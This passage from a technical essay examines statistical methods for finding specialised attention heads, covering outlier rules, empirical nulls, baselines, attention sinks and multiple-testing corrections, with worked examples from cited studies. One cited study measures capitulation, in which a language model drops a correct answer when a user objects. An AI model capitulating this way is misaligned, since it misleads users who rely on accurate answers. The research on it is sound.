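| 16 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 2 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 5.48 | 4 |
| 1,152 | 33.93 | 33.91 | 158 |

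Statisticians call this effect masking, a term unrelated to masking a head's attention. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate it with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The last two are clearly outliers, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91.

One remedy is to remove the strongest values one at a time. *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example with 54 values. A test for a single outlier detects none at the 5% level, because the most extreme value has a z-score of 3.12 and the critical value is 3.16. The generalised test removes that value, recomputes the mean and standard deviation, and repeats the process up to a maximum that the researcher sets. The third value removed has a z-score of 3.18, just above its critical value of 3.14, so all three count as outliers. In a layer with five equally strong heads and 27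 near zero, the fifth strong head has a z-score of about 5.1 after the other four are removed. Its critical value is about 2.9, so this test would identify all five.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin prefer to replace the mean and standard deviation with quantities that a few extreme values barely affect. Their modified z-score is

$$z^{\text{med}}_h = \frac{0.6745\,(M_h - \tilde{M})}{\text{MAD}}$$

where $\tilde{M}$ is the median score and MAD is the median of the absolute distances from it. For normally distributed scores, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant puts the result on the usual scale. A single extreme value can make a mean or a standard deviation arbitrarily large, whereas nearly half the values would have to be extreme to do this to a median. The two outliers among the ten numbers now score 25.9 and 26.3, far above the recommended cut-off of 3.5.

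This method can also fail on attention scores. If more than half the heads have exactly the same score, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. This would happen with the selection frequency from the localization-head study, which is 0 for most heads because they fail the cut-off on mass. If most scores are merely close to zero, the MAD is tiny and trivial differences look large. With a median of 0.002 and a MAD of 0.0005, any head above 0.0046 counts as an outlier, although it may give the target less than half a percent of its attention. Setting a separate minimum for attention mass would exclude such heads.

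### Skewed scores without a distinct group

Only 0.6% of a normal distribution lies above a z-score of 2.5, but attention scores are seldom normal. The gaze scores, for instance, have a long upper tail, which an exponential distribution models simply. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so a z-score of 2.5 corresponds to a score of 3.5 times the mean, and $e^{-3.5}$, or 3.0%, of heads score higher. Among 1,152 heads, that is about 35, compared with 7 under a normal distribution. These 35 heads come from the same distribution as the rest, with no gap between the two groups.

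A stricter cut-off does not remove the problem. About eight of the 1,152 exponential scores would have a z-score above 4, whereas a normal distribution would almost never produce a score that high, and the highest z-score would typically be near 6.6. Median-based z-scores make the problem worse. The median of an exponential distribution is 0.69 times its mean and the MAD is 0.48 times its mean, so the cut-off of 3.5 falls at 3.19 times the mean, and 4.1% of the heads exceed it.

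| Rule | Heads selected from 1,152 normal scores | Heads selected from 1,152 exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| z-score above 2.5 | 7 | 35 |
| Median-based z-score above 3.5 | Usually none | 47 |
| Top 5% | 58 | 58 |

Like any top-K rule, the top-5% rule returns the same number of heads whatever the data, here 58 because 5% of 1,152 is 57.6.

Changing the scale can also make the outliers disappear. If a researcher takes the logarithm of each exponential score first, the long tail moves to the low end, and a z-score above 2.5 would require a score nearly 14 times the original mean. The expected number of heads above the 2.5 threshold falls from 35 to about 0.001, while the order of the heads and their percentile ranks stay the same. Neither scale is correct in general, so a researcher who claims that certain heads are outliers should show that the claim holds on both scales or explain why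 one of them is appropriate. Iglewicz and Hoaglin note more generally that an outlier may only indicate that the researcher assumed the wrong distribution.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example of a real gap. Among the 144 heads of a chest X-ray model, one put 0.346 of its attention on a single patch, while the next highest put 0.124. If the scores were exponential and the second-highest were typical of its rank, the mean score would be about 0.027, and a gap of at least 0.222 at the top would occur about three times in 10,000. This rough calculation makes an ordinary skewed tail an unlikely explanation. The same head barely stands out when ranked by attention entropy. Its entropy was 2.88 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), compared with 2.91 and 2.97 for two heads whose largest weights were only about 0.09.

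### Estimating the ordinary heads from the data

Where the ordinary heads do not follow a known distribution, a researcher can try to estimate one. The statistician Bradley Efron, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004), developed such a method for studies that test hundreds or thousands of cases at once. It treats the values as a mixture of an ordinary group with density $f_0$ and an interesting group with density $f_1$:

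$$f(z) = p_0 f_0(z) + p_1 f_1(z), \qquad \Pr(\text{ordinary}\mid z) = \frac{p_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two groups. To find $f_0$, Efron fits a normal curve, called the empirical null, to the central peak of the histogram, assuming that nearly all the values there are ordinary. The method also assumes that no more than about 10% of the cases are interesting.

The choice of null distribution can decide the result. Efron analysed 444 z-statistics from a study of whether HIV drugs cause mutations at particular sites in the virus. The theoretical null, which describes drugs with no effect, had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The empirical null, fitted to the central peak of the data, had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. The estimated upper bound on the probability that a value of −3 was ordinary was 0.097 under the theoretical null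 and 0.612 under the empirical one. A later review, *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008), reports that switching to the empirical null reduced the discoveries in a breast-cancer gene study from 107 to none and raised those in an HIV gene study from 22 to 180.

The idea suits z-statistics across inputs, which can be very large for a head that differs only slightly from uniform attention. An empirical null would compare each head with the bulk of the others instead of with a theoretical curve that almost every head violates. It needs a central peak with two sides, however. Attention mass cannot fall below zero, and when most heads are near that boundary the histogram may have only a right-hand side. Efron's formula takes the width of the null from the curvature of the log density at the peak:

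$$\sigma_0 = \left[-\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\log f(z)\right]^{-1/2}$$

The log density of an exponential distribution is a straight line with no curvature, so the width is undefined.

The method gives an answer for a skewed distribution with a proper peak, but the answer can be wrong. Suppose each head's score is the sum of two independent exponential values, each with a mean of 1. The histogram peaks at 1, and the formula gives a width of 1, although the true standard deviation is 1.41. Selecting every head for which $f_0/f$ is at most 0.20 then picks about 170 of 1,152 heads, even though all the heads belong to a single group. That is 15% of the heads, which exceeds the 10% limit, and a careful researcher would take this as a warning.

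Other mixture models have the same problem. Two normal curves usually fit a skewed histogram better than one, so software that compares them may report two groups where there is only one. Efron notes in the 2008 review that researchers must restrict the shape of $f_0$, the distribution of the ordinary group, to separate the two groups. Otherwise, part of the interesting group could equally well belong to the tail of the ordinary one.

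### Within a layer or across the model

All of these methods also depend on which heads the researcher includes. If z-scores are calculated within each layer, a head with an attention mass of 0.80 has a z-score of 2 in a layer where the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.10. A head with a mass of 0.05 has a z-score of 3 in a layer where the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01. A cut-off of 2.5 therefore selects the second head, which gives the target 5% of its attention, and rejects the first, which gives it 80%.

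If the two layers have equal numbers of heads and the researcher pools them, the mean becomes 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.30. The z-scores change to 1.64 and −0.87, which reverses the order. An average head from the first layer now scores 0.97, far above the head that stood out in the second. The within-layer score identifies heads that differ from others receiving the same input vectors, which is what a researcher needs to study how heads divide the work within a layer. To find the model's main routes from image to text, the researcher needs something closer to the model-wide score, which identifies the heads that attend to the target most.

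Kadir and Sonntag point out that a few layers can dominate when a researcher ranks all heads jointly. Their alternative is to take a fixed number of heads from every layer. This ensures that every layer is represented, but it also forces a selection from layers where no head attends to the target. Taking a fixed percentage of each layer's heads has the same effect and adds a rounding problem. The top 5% of a 32-head layer is 1.6 heads, so the researcher selects 36 heads from a 36-layer model by rounding down or 72 by rounding up.

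Excluding some layers changes the baseline for heads in all the others. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) excluded the first three layers of a vision-language model because they are known to attend to the image globally. It then scored only the heads in the half of the layers with the highest image attention. Suppose a 32-layer model has a mean image mass of 0.60 in its first three layers and 0.10 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.08 within each group. A later head with a mass of 0.50 has a model-wide z-score of 2.1 if the early layers are included and 5.0 if they are not. The exclusion may be well founded, but readers need to know about it to interpret the z-score.

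### Choosing a baseline

Comparing a head with other heads shows only that it is unusual among them. Other baselines address different explanations for a high score, and the simplest is uniform attention, which gives every token an equal share. If 576 of the 640 input tokens are image tokens, uniform attention gives the image 90% of the attention. A head can give it at most 100%, so the ratio of the head's score to the uniform baseline cannot exceed 1.11, and it will never single out a head that prefers the image as a whole. The ratio is much more useful for small targets. An object that covers 32 of the 640 tokens gets 5% under uniform attention, so the ratio can reach 20.

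Suppose a head puts 0.12 of its attention on the object, a dog. The table compares 0.12 with invented but plausible values for five baselines.

| Baseline | Attention mass under the baseline | Excess | What may still explain the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other heads in the layer | 0.04 | 0.08 | The head attends to images more than its neighbours do |
| Uniform attention | 0.05 | 0.07 | The head prefers images, or the centre of images |
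| The same model before training | 0.05 | 0.07 | Any effect of training on attention |
| Shuffled targets: outlines of objects from other photographs | 0.09 | 0.03 | The dog is conspicuous |
| Control prompt: the same dog, with a question about a tree | 0.11 | 0.01 | Chance variation between prompts |

The head looks strongly specialised compared with the first three baselines, but hardly specialised compared with the last. For shuffled targets, the researcher scores the same attention map against object outlines from other pictures, which accounts for the size and usual position of objects. But shuffling breaks every link between the head and the object, including links irrelevant to the question. Efron raises a related objection to shuffled data in genetics, where the method cannot detect the influence of unrecorded variables.

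A control prompt keeps the picture and changes only the target of the question, so comparing against it removes the effects of position, size and conspicuousness. Gandikota and Bau had the data for such a baseline, because they asked six questions about each comic strip. The control works best when the two questions are worded identically except for the target, as theirs were, because a difference in length or phrasing could itself change the attention.

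Another possibility is to keep the model and remove the content of the picture. Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, did this for vision transformers, either by resampling an image's pixels at random or by drawing new ones from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance in each colour channel. They ran the model on the resulting noise and used the mean $\hat{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$ of its attention scores to convert the score $a_i$ of each patch in the real image:

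$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

The method cleans up attention maps averaged over all the heads of the last layer and does not select heads. A researcher could apply it to one head at a time, but with caution for two reasons. First, Chung and Laletin pool the noise scores of all patches into a single mean and standard deviation. A patch that receives heavy attention whatever the image shows would still have a high z-score, whereas a separate baseline for each position would remove this effect. Second, they tested the method by inserting squares of noise into real images, and the scores in those squares often differed from the baseline. They dropped the images with large differences and focused on those where the mean z-score in the square lay between −1 and 1, so the test covers cases where the baseline fitted reasonably well.

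The heads of an untrained model should attend almost uniformly, so exceeding that baseline shows only that training had some effect. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used a related baseline when measuring how far the weights of two heads operate in the same directions. In GPT2-small, this overlap can range from 0 to 64. For random directions, their formula gives a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.11, so an overlap of 6 would have a z-score of about 6 even though it is low on the scale. Even the type of weight pairing closest to the random baseline had a visibly different spread. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests that use this baseline as the null hypothesis, and recommend a baseline built from the observed weights for comparing types of pairing.

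### Visual attention sinks

A head can pass several of these comparisons by attending to image tokens that carry little information. In *See What You Are Told*, a separate paper from their work on localization heads, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied image tokens that receive heavy attention whichever word the model is processing. LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to the same irrelevant patches for "knife" as for "cup", and most of these patches lie in the background.

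Kang and colleagues identify the sinks from the vectors that represent the tokens, without using the attention weights. A few fixed positions in a sink's vector hold extremely large values. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are positions 1415 and 2533, the same ones that mark the start token in the underlying language model. A token counts as a sink if the larger absolute value at these two positions is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector.

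Blocking the text tokens from attending to the sinks barely changed the model's performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. The sinks also added much less to the text tokens' vectors than other image tokens did, when the calculation included value vectors as well as attention weights. A head's attention mass on the image is therefore poor evidence that the head is gathering visual information if most of that mass falls on sinks.

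For selecting heads, Kang and colleagues use the share of image attention that does not go to sinks:

$$r_h = \frac{\text{attention mass on image tokens that are not sinks}}{\text{attention mass on all image tokens}}$$

Consider a head that puts 0.70 of its attention on the image, including 0.65 on sinks, and another that puts 0.25 on the image, including 0.02 on sinks. Ranking by image mass puts the first head higher, but its non-sink ratio, the share of its image attention that falls outside sinks, is 0.07, compared with 0.92 for the second. Kang and colleagues first discard heads with an image mass below 0.2, to exclude those that almost ignore the image. They call the remaining heads that also pass the non-sink ratio criterion image-centric.

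Kang and colleagues set the cut-off on the ratio at 0.8 for general questions about images, 0.5 for tests of hallucination and 0.9 for tasks that require close visual inspection, so a head can be image-centric for one group of benchmarks and not for another. They then moved attention from sinks to other image tokens in the selected heads. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual and language skills, from 31.1 to 33.7, whereas doing the same in every head left the model unable to answer. The change must therefore be confined to some heads, but testing whether the ratio finds the best ones would require a comparison with a random set of the same size.

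Sinks among the text tokens also distort the comparison, because they reduce the attention left for the image. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that start tokens and tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, receive extreme attention in every layer of LLaMA2-7B, although their value vectors are comparatively small. Their share of attention ranged from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. Suppose one head puts 0.95 of its attention on such tokens and 0.04 on the image, while another puts 0.20 on them and 0.40 on the image. The second head puts ten times as much of its total attention on the image as the first. If the sinks are excluded, however, the first head puts 80% of its remaining attention on the image and the second only 50%.

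## Studies that test each head for significance

Some researchers test each head for significance instead of applying a cut-off to its score. The conclusions such a test can support depend on its null hypothesis and on what the researcher treats as one observation.

### Testing every head in BERT

In 2021, Pande and colleagues proposed one test for all kinds of attention head because earlier studies had used a different rule for each. Voita and colleagues, for example, called a head local if its largest attention weight fell on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it identified grammatical relations at least 10% better than a simple baseline.

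The common test starts from an attention sieve, the set of tokens that a head with a given role should attend to. For a local head, the sieve contains the tokens up to two positions away. For a syntactic head, it contains the words that a parser links grammatically to the current one, and for a block head, the tokens of the same sentence. The sieve of a delimiter head contains the markers that BERT adds at the start of the input and after each sentence. The sieve bias of head $h$ for role $f$, at token $t$ of input $I$, is

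$$\beta_h^f(t,I) = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_h(t,s)}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t' \in I} \alpha_h(t,t')}$$

where $S$ is the sieve and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight. This is the ratio to uniform attention from before, calculated for one token at a time. In a 50-token input with three delimiters, a head reaches a sieve bias of 3 by putting 18% of its attention on them.

Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for four language tasks and ran 1,000 inputs per task, each of which gave one score. They then ran a one-tailed version of the z-test described earlier, with the null hypothesis that a head's mean sieve bias is at most 3. Testing 144 heads for four roles on four tasks takes about 2,300 tests, and they report no correction for multiple testing.

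On average over the tasks, 73% of the heads qualified as delimiter heads, and only 9% had no role. Since about nine heads in ten had at least one role, having a role does not single out specialised heads. Pande and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues' hypothesis that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to do, so many of the delimiter heads may just be using the markers as attention sinks.

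Only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. Pande and colleagues took this as a sign that the test gives clear decisions, and as support for their threshold. But a large sample produces the same pattern with almost any threshold. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 2.5 and 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.079, and the p-value depends on the mean as follows:

| Mean sieve bias | Test statistic $Z$ | p-value |
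|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | −3.8 | 0.9999 |
| 2.9 | −1.3 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 3.5 | 6.3 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

Only heads with a mean between 2.87 and 3.13 have p-values that aren't close to 0 or 1. For all the others, the test gives the same result as checking whether the mean is above 3. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests, would only raise the mean a head needs to pass from 3.13 to about 3.32. Changing the threshold from 3 to 2 or 4 could change the labels of many more heads.

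Pande and colleagues set the threshold using the same scores they then tested. They found a mean of about 2.8 over all heads, roles and inputs, and rounded it up to 3. They also argued that three times the even share is a reasonable meaning of "biased". But a threshold based on the overall mean makes a head's label depend on which other roles are in the study, because adding a role with high scores could raise the threshold for the rest. The test also treats the threshold as fixed, although a different sample of inputs or roles could have led to 4.

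A single threshold also suits some roles better than others, because the sieve bias cannot exceed $|I|/|S|$. Suppose an input has two sentences, of $a$ and $b$ tokens, and a block head keeps all its attention within the current sentence. The sieve bias is then $(a+b)/a$ at each token of the first sentence and $(a+b)/b$ at each token of the second. The average over all the tokens is exactly 2, so even a perfect block head would fail. Pande and colleagues nevertheless report block heads in all three tasks with paired sentences, so they must have averaged the scores or counted the tokens differently. Counting padding, the blank tokens that bring inputs to equal length, would raise the ratio.

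They argue for testing because a few extreme sentences can push a head's mean above 3, as in the skewed head described earlier. The test guards against drawing conclusions from a mean that is too uncertain, but it does not solve the problem of skew, because its null hypothesis is also about the mean. Suppose a head has a sieve bias of 0.5 in nine sentences out of ten and 40 in the tenth. Its mean is 4.45, its standard deviation is 11.85, and with 1,000 inputs $Z$ is 3.9. The head passes easily, although in 90% of sentences it gives the target less than an even share of attention. A test of whether the sieve bias exceeds 3 in most sentences would reject the head.

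### Attention to a disambiguating word

A threshold of 3 is a strict version of the comparison with uniform attention. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, instead compared each head with its own ordinary behaviour. They studied Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. They used sentences with an ambiguous noun, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which the adjective determines whether the lamb is food or an animal. They scored each head by its attention from the noun to the adjective.

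The adjective always comes just before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token everywhere would get a high score. Rivière and Trott therefore subtracted from each head's score its average attention from any token in the sentence to the one before it. Their null hypothesis was that the mean difference is zero or less. They tested it with a one-tailed paired t-test, which uses the difference between two measurements from the same sentence.

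They ran the test for every head at every checkpoint. This took 3,696 tests for the smallest model, Pythia-14M (24 heads at 154 checkpoints), and 7,680 for Pythia-410M (384 heads at 20 checkpoints). To correct for running so many tests, they controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M passed the significance test during training, but only head 2 was still significant at the end. Its mean attention to the adjective was 0.76, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean of the model's 24 heads. The highest possible z-score for that many heads is 4.8. In Pythia-410M, 11 heads passed, or 3% of the total. The share is small partly because the baseline removes the most obvious alternative explanation before the test begins.

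### Repeated words in GPT-2 small

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text. The paper compares them to Bloom filters, data structures that check whether an item belongs to a set and sometimes give false positives. Balogh wrote 100 sentences that repeat a word, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Each had a matching sentence without the repetition and another that replaced the second occurrence with a synonym, such as "physician" for "doctor".

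For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Balogh tested whether attention from a repeated token to its first occurrence was higher than attention from an unrepeated token to a random earlier position. Balogh used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, so a few extreme sentences affect it less than they would affect a test of means. A Bonferroni correction lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

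Besides statistical significance, Balogh required a head to attend to the first occurrence more than three times as much as to the baseline position, to have a mean attention above 0.05, and to miss fewer than 10% of repetitions. Four heads met these criteria, all with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. They put 28% to 48% of their attention on the first occurrence, which is 51 to 146 times the baseline. The next head reached only 2.7 times the baseline, so the exact cut-off for this ratio hardly matters.

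Another p-value in the study adds no further evidence. Balogh drew random groups of four heads 10,000 times, and none had an average ratio as high as that of the four candidates. The candidates have the four highest ratios of all 144 heads, so only one of the 17 million possible groups can match their average. The test would give the same result for the top four heads on any score, including random numbers.

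### One head named in advance

The number of tests is not a problem if the researcher names a single head before looking at the data. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with L22H6 (layer 22, head 6) in CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Gandelsman and colleagues had reported in 2024 that this head responds strongly to animals. The paper mainly demonstrates a method that supplements scarce real data with AI-generated data, but it also reports an ordinary test on photographs alone.

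They scored the head by its output rather than its attention. For each image patch, they measured how far the head's contribution points in the direction of the text "a photo of an animal", then averaged the absolute values over the patches to get one score per image. The null hypothesis was that the scores of animal and non-animal images have the same distribution. If so, the labels are interchangeable, so they shuffled the labels 10,000 times and counted how often the difference in mean scores was at least as large as the observed difference.

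Bashari and colleagues set the significance level at 10% and repeated the test 100 times with different images. At sample sizes of 45 or more, nearly every repetition rejected the null hypothesis. They didn't correct for other heads, and didn't need to. But the result doesn't show whether L22H6 is unusual, since many of the model's other 383 heads might pass the same test.

The choice of images also limits the conclusion. The three animal classes were all dogs (Labrador retrievers, English springer spaniels and kuvaszes), and the other classes were lighters, tennis balls and stinkhorns, a kind of fungus, so a head that responds to fur would pass. The absolute values also make the score ambiguous, because a patch pointing strongly away from the animal direction raises it as much as one pointing towards it.

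Bashari and colleagues checked the false positive rate by comparing two groups of non-animal classes. With photographs, the test rejected the null hypothesis in fewer than 10% of repetitions, as it should. With AI-generated images alone, it did so very often. The null hypothesis is only that the two sets of images produce the same scores, so any difference between the sets that affects the head can lead to a rejection.

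Other researchers have tested selected heads as a group. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a t-test to compare the heads selected for each of eight functions with random heads, and reports p-values below 0.05. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) starts from four heads that ablation (disabling heads and measuring the effect) had identified in a language model. All four were among the 38 highest of 192 heads on a text-copying score, which has a probability of 0.0013 by chance. Such a result can be convincing about the group, but it does not establish each head's role, because a few strong heads can produce a difference in the group's average.

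### Significance and size

None of these p-values measures how strongly a head prefers its target or how much the model depends on that head. Rivière and Trott's results illustrate this clearly. They tested whether the heads they had identified matter by setting the matrices that produce the heads' queries and keys to zero. They then compared distances between the model's representations of a noun in two sentences with human ratings of how related the two meanings were. They reported the match as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain.

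In Pythia-14M, disabling the selected heads lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer, a large effect for a model whose best layer reaches only 0.15. In Pythia-410M, the difference was 0.001, while the intact model reaches 0.524. Both results are significant (p ≤ 0.001), so the p-values alone do not show that the effect is about 30 times smaller in the larger model. The effect also disappears in that model's best layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads in the larger model may do the same work.

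Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, found a similar gap between significance and use. They studied capitulation, in which a language model gives up a correct answer because the user objects, and looked for a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates these cases from ones where the model holds firm. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a random case of capitulation scores higher than a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance level.

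In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction reached 0.71, above the significance threshold of 0.60 obtained by shuffling the outcomes. Yet removing the direction did not make the model switch to a wrong answer less often. The rate changed by +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to +4.8. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction reached 0.78, removing it lowered the rate by 4.8 points, from 17.8% to 13.0%.

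Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of the separation, rather than its significance, predicts whether a direction matters. They base this rule on only three models. They say that removing a significant but weak direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, but the confidence interval runs from −5.9 to +2.1 points, so the effect could be as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is stronger evidence because its interval excludes a reduction that large.

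### Several observations from one sentence

Most standard tests assume that the observations are independent. Balogh's tests used 238 observations from 100 sentences, because a sentence can contain more than one repeated token. Tokens in the same sentence share its words, length and structure, so a head that attends strongly at one of them will tend to do so at the others. If each sentence supplies $m$ observations and the correlation between observations from the same sentence is $\rho$, the information in $n$ observations is roughly that of

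$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an average of 2.38 observations per sentence, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 238 observations to about 141, and a correlation of 1 reduces them to 100.

This doesn't affect the four candidate heads, whose attention to repeated tokens is so far above the baseline that 100 observations would be more than enough, but it could change the result for a borderline head. A test statistic of 3.9 gives a p-value of 0.00005, which is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.00035. If the effective sample size is 100 instead of 238, the statistic falls to 2.5 and the p-value rises to 0.006, so the result is no longer significant.

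The effect is stronger with longer texts. Balogh repeated the measurements on 761 passages of natural text, which contained 35,998 pairs of repeated tokens, or about 47 per passage. Even a correlation of 0.1 within passages would make these equivalent to only about 6,400 independent pairs. Testing Deng and Yang's image heads on their 64,000 generated tokens would present the same problem, since the tokens came from only 500 photographs.

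Sentences can also depend on one another. In Rivière and Trott's data, each of the 84 nouns appears in four sentences, for a total of 336. A head that responds well to "lamb" in one sentence may do so in all four. If responses to sentences sharing a noun had a correlation of 0.5, the 336 sentences would be equivalent to about 134 independent ones. Similarly, a head that is significant at 20 consecutive checkpoints has not passed 20 independent tests, because each checkpoint continues the training of the previous one and is tested on the same sentences.

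The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each sentence, noun or photograph and treat each average as one observation. Another is to resample whole groups. Aamir and Bin Adil's data included several conversations about each question, so they calculated confidence intervals for the effect of removing a direction by resampling questions at random and keeping each question's conversations together.

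### Confounds that survive a correction

Correcting for multiple tests lowers the p-value threshold for significance but does not change the comparison being tested. If something other than the proposed role raises a head's score, the p-value will shrink as more inputs are tested, and the head will eventually pass any correction.

Grammatically related words are often close together, and in Pande and colleagues' study, an average of 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads. The test could not show which of the two roles explained the attention.

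Rivière and Trott separated two such explanations by inserting a phrase with little meaning between the adjective and the noun, as in "marinated sort of lamb". In Pythia-14M, the only head still significant at the end of training, head 2 of layer 3, then attended mainly to the inserted word next to the noun. Head 1 of the same layer, which was no longer significant by then, continued to attend to the adjective. The head that passed the corrected test was therefore the one with the less interesting behaviour. Subtracting a head's average attention to the previous token does not help if the head attends to it more strongly from nouns than from other words.

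Their search for heads that develop along with the model's ability has a different confound. They regressed the model's $R^2$ at each checkpoint on a head's attention to the adjective, again with a false-discovery-rate correction, and found that some heads accounted for as much as 77% of the variation. But both quantities change during training. In Pythia-14M, the logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85%, so a close match between the two curves is weak evidence that the head and the ability are connected.

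One of Balogh's four candidates, L3H0 (head 0 of layer 3), failed a later control. A Bloom filter makes more false positives as it fills up, and L3H0 seemed to do the same: the more distinct tokens the context contained, the more often the head responded to a new token as if it were a repetition. The theoretical formula for a Bloom filter fitted this curve with an $R^2$ of 0.99. However, the contexts with more distinct tokens were also longer. Balogh repeated the experiment with every context padded to 200 tokens and obtained these false positive rates:

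| Distinct tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 behaved exactly like the control heads, and its rate no longer depended on the number of distinct tokens. Balogh concluded that context length had produced the original curve and reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to earlier text in general. L3H0's p-value in the test for repeated words had been below 10⁻²⁰, like those of the other three heads.

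The reclassification may go too far. In a related analysis, Balogh counted a false positive whenever a head's total attention to earlier tokens exceeded 0.1. If the same rule applied here, a head that puts just over a tenth of its attention on the first token, as many heads with an attention sink do, would have a false-positive rate of 100% whatever else it does. General attention to earlier text also does not explain why L3H0 attended to the first occurrence of a repeated word 51 times as much as to the baseline position. The control refutes the Bloom-filter curve for L3H0 but leaves open whether the head also detects repetition.

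Heads in a model's first layer can serve as a check for confounds because they have access to little more than the individual tokens. Aamir and Bin Adil used them this way when they scanned between 336 and 1,920 heads per model for outputs that distinguish capitulation from holding firm. They shuffled the outcomes among the conversations about each question 200 times and recorded the highest AUROC that any head reached in each shuffle. In Qwen2.5-7B, 12 of the 784 heads exceeded the 95th percentile of these maxima, a threshold that strictly corrects for the number of heads.

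A first-layer head cannot yet represent whether the model is about to give in, but 57% of the first-layer heads in Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their individual thresholds (the mean of a head's shuffled scores plus two standard deviations), compared with 25% in the middle third of the layers. These first-layer heads were probably detecting the wording of the user's objection, which took a different form in each conversation about the same question, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of disappointment. Some forms led the model to give in more often than others, so a head could predict the outcome from the wording. Shuffling the outcomes also removes their link with the wording, so a head that detects only the wording can exceed both its individual threshold and the corrected one.

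## Errors from testing many heads and reporting the best

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one out of twenty cases where the null hypothesis is true, so a researcher who tests every head in a large model can expect dozens of false positives. Standard corrections reduce that number. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring head and reports that same score as its strength makes a separate error, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high.

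### How many false positives to expect

Suppose that none of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B has any preference for the target, and that each head's z-statistic across inputs follows a standard normal distribution. The expected number of false positives is the number of tests multiplied by the significance level. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) illustrates this rule with 60 tests and three false positives. For 1,152 heads, the expected counts are 58 with a p-value below 0.05, 7 with a z-statistic above 2.5 and 1.6 with a z-statistic above 3. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one z-statistic exceeds 3 is 79%.

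The number of tests grows with everything else the researcher varies. The last column of the table gives the z-statistic a head must reach to be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

| What the researcher tests | Number of tests | Expected false positives at 0.05 | z-statistic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 32 heads | 32 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| All 36 layers | 1,152 | 58 | 3.9 |
| All layers, four roles | 4,608 | 230 | 4.2 |
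| Four roles, three prompt wordings | 13,824 | 691 | 4.5 |
| Four roles, three wordings, ten checkpoints | 138,240 | 6,912 | 5.0 |

A correction for multiple testing should count every test that the researcher would have reported if it had been significant, even if most never reach the final paper. Pande and colleagues ran about 2,300 uncorrected tests, which would give about 115 false positives if every head's true mean lay exactly at their threshold.

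### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

With 1,152 one-sided tests at 0.05, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.000043, or a z-statistic of about 3.9. This keeps the familywise error rate, the probability of one or more false positives across all the tests, at or below 0.05, regardless of any dependence between heads.

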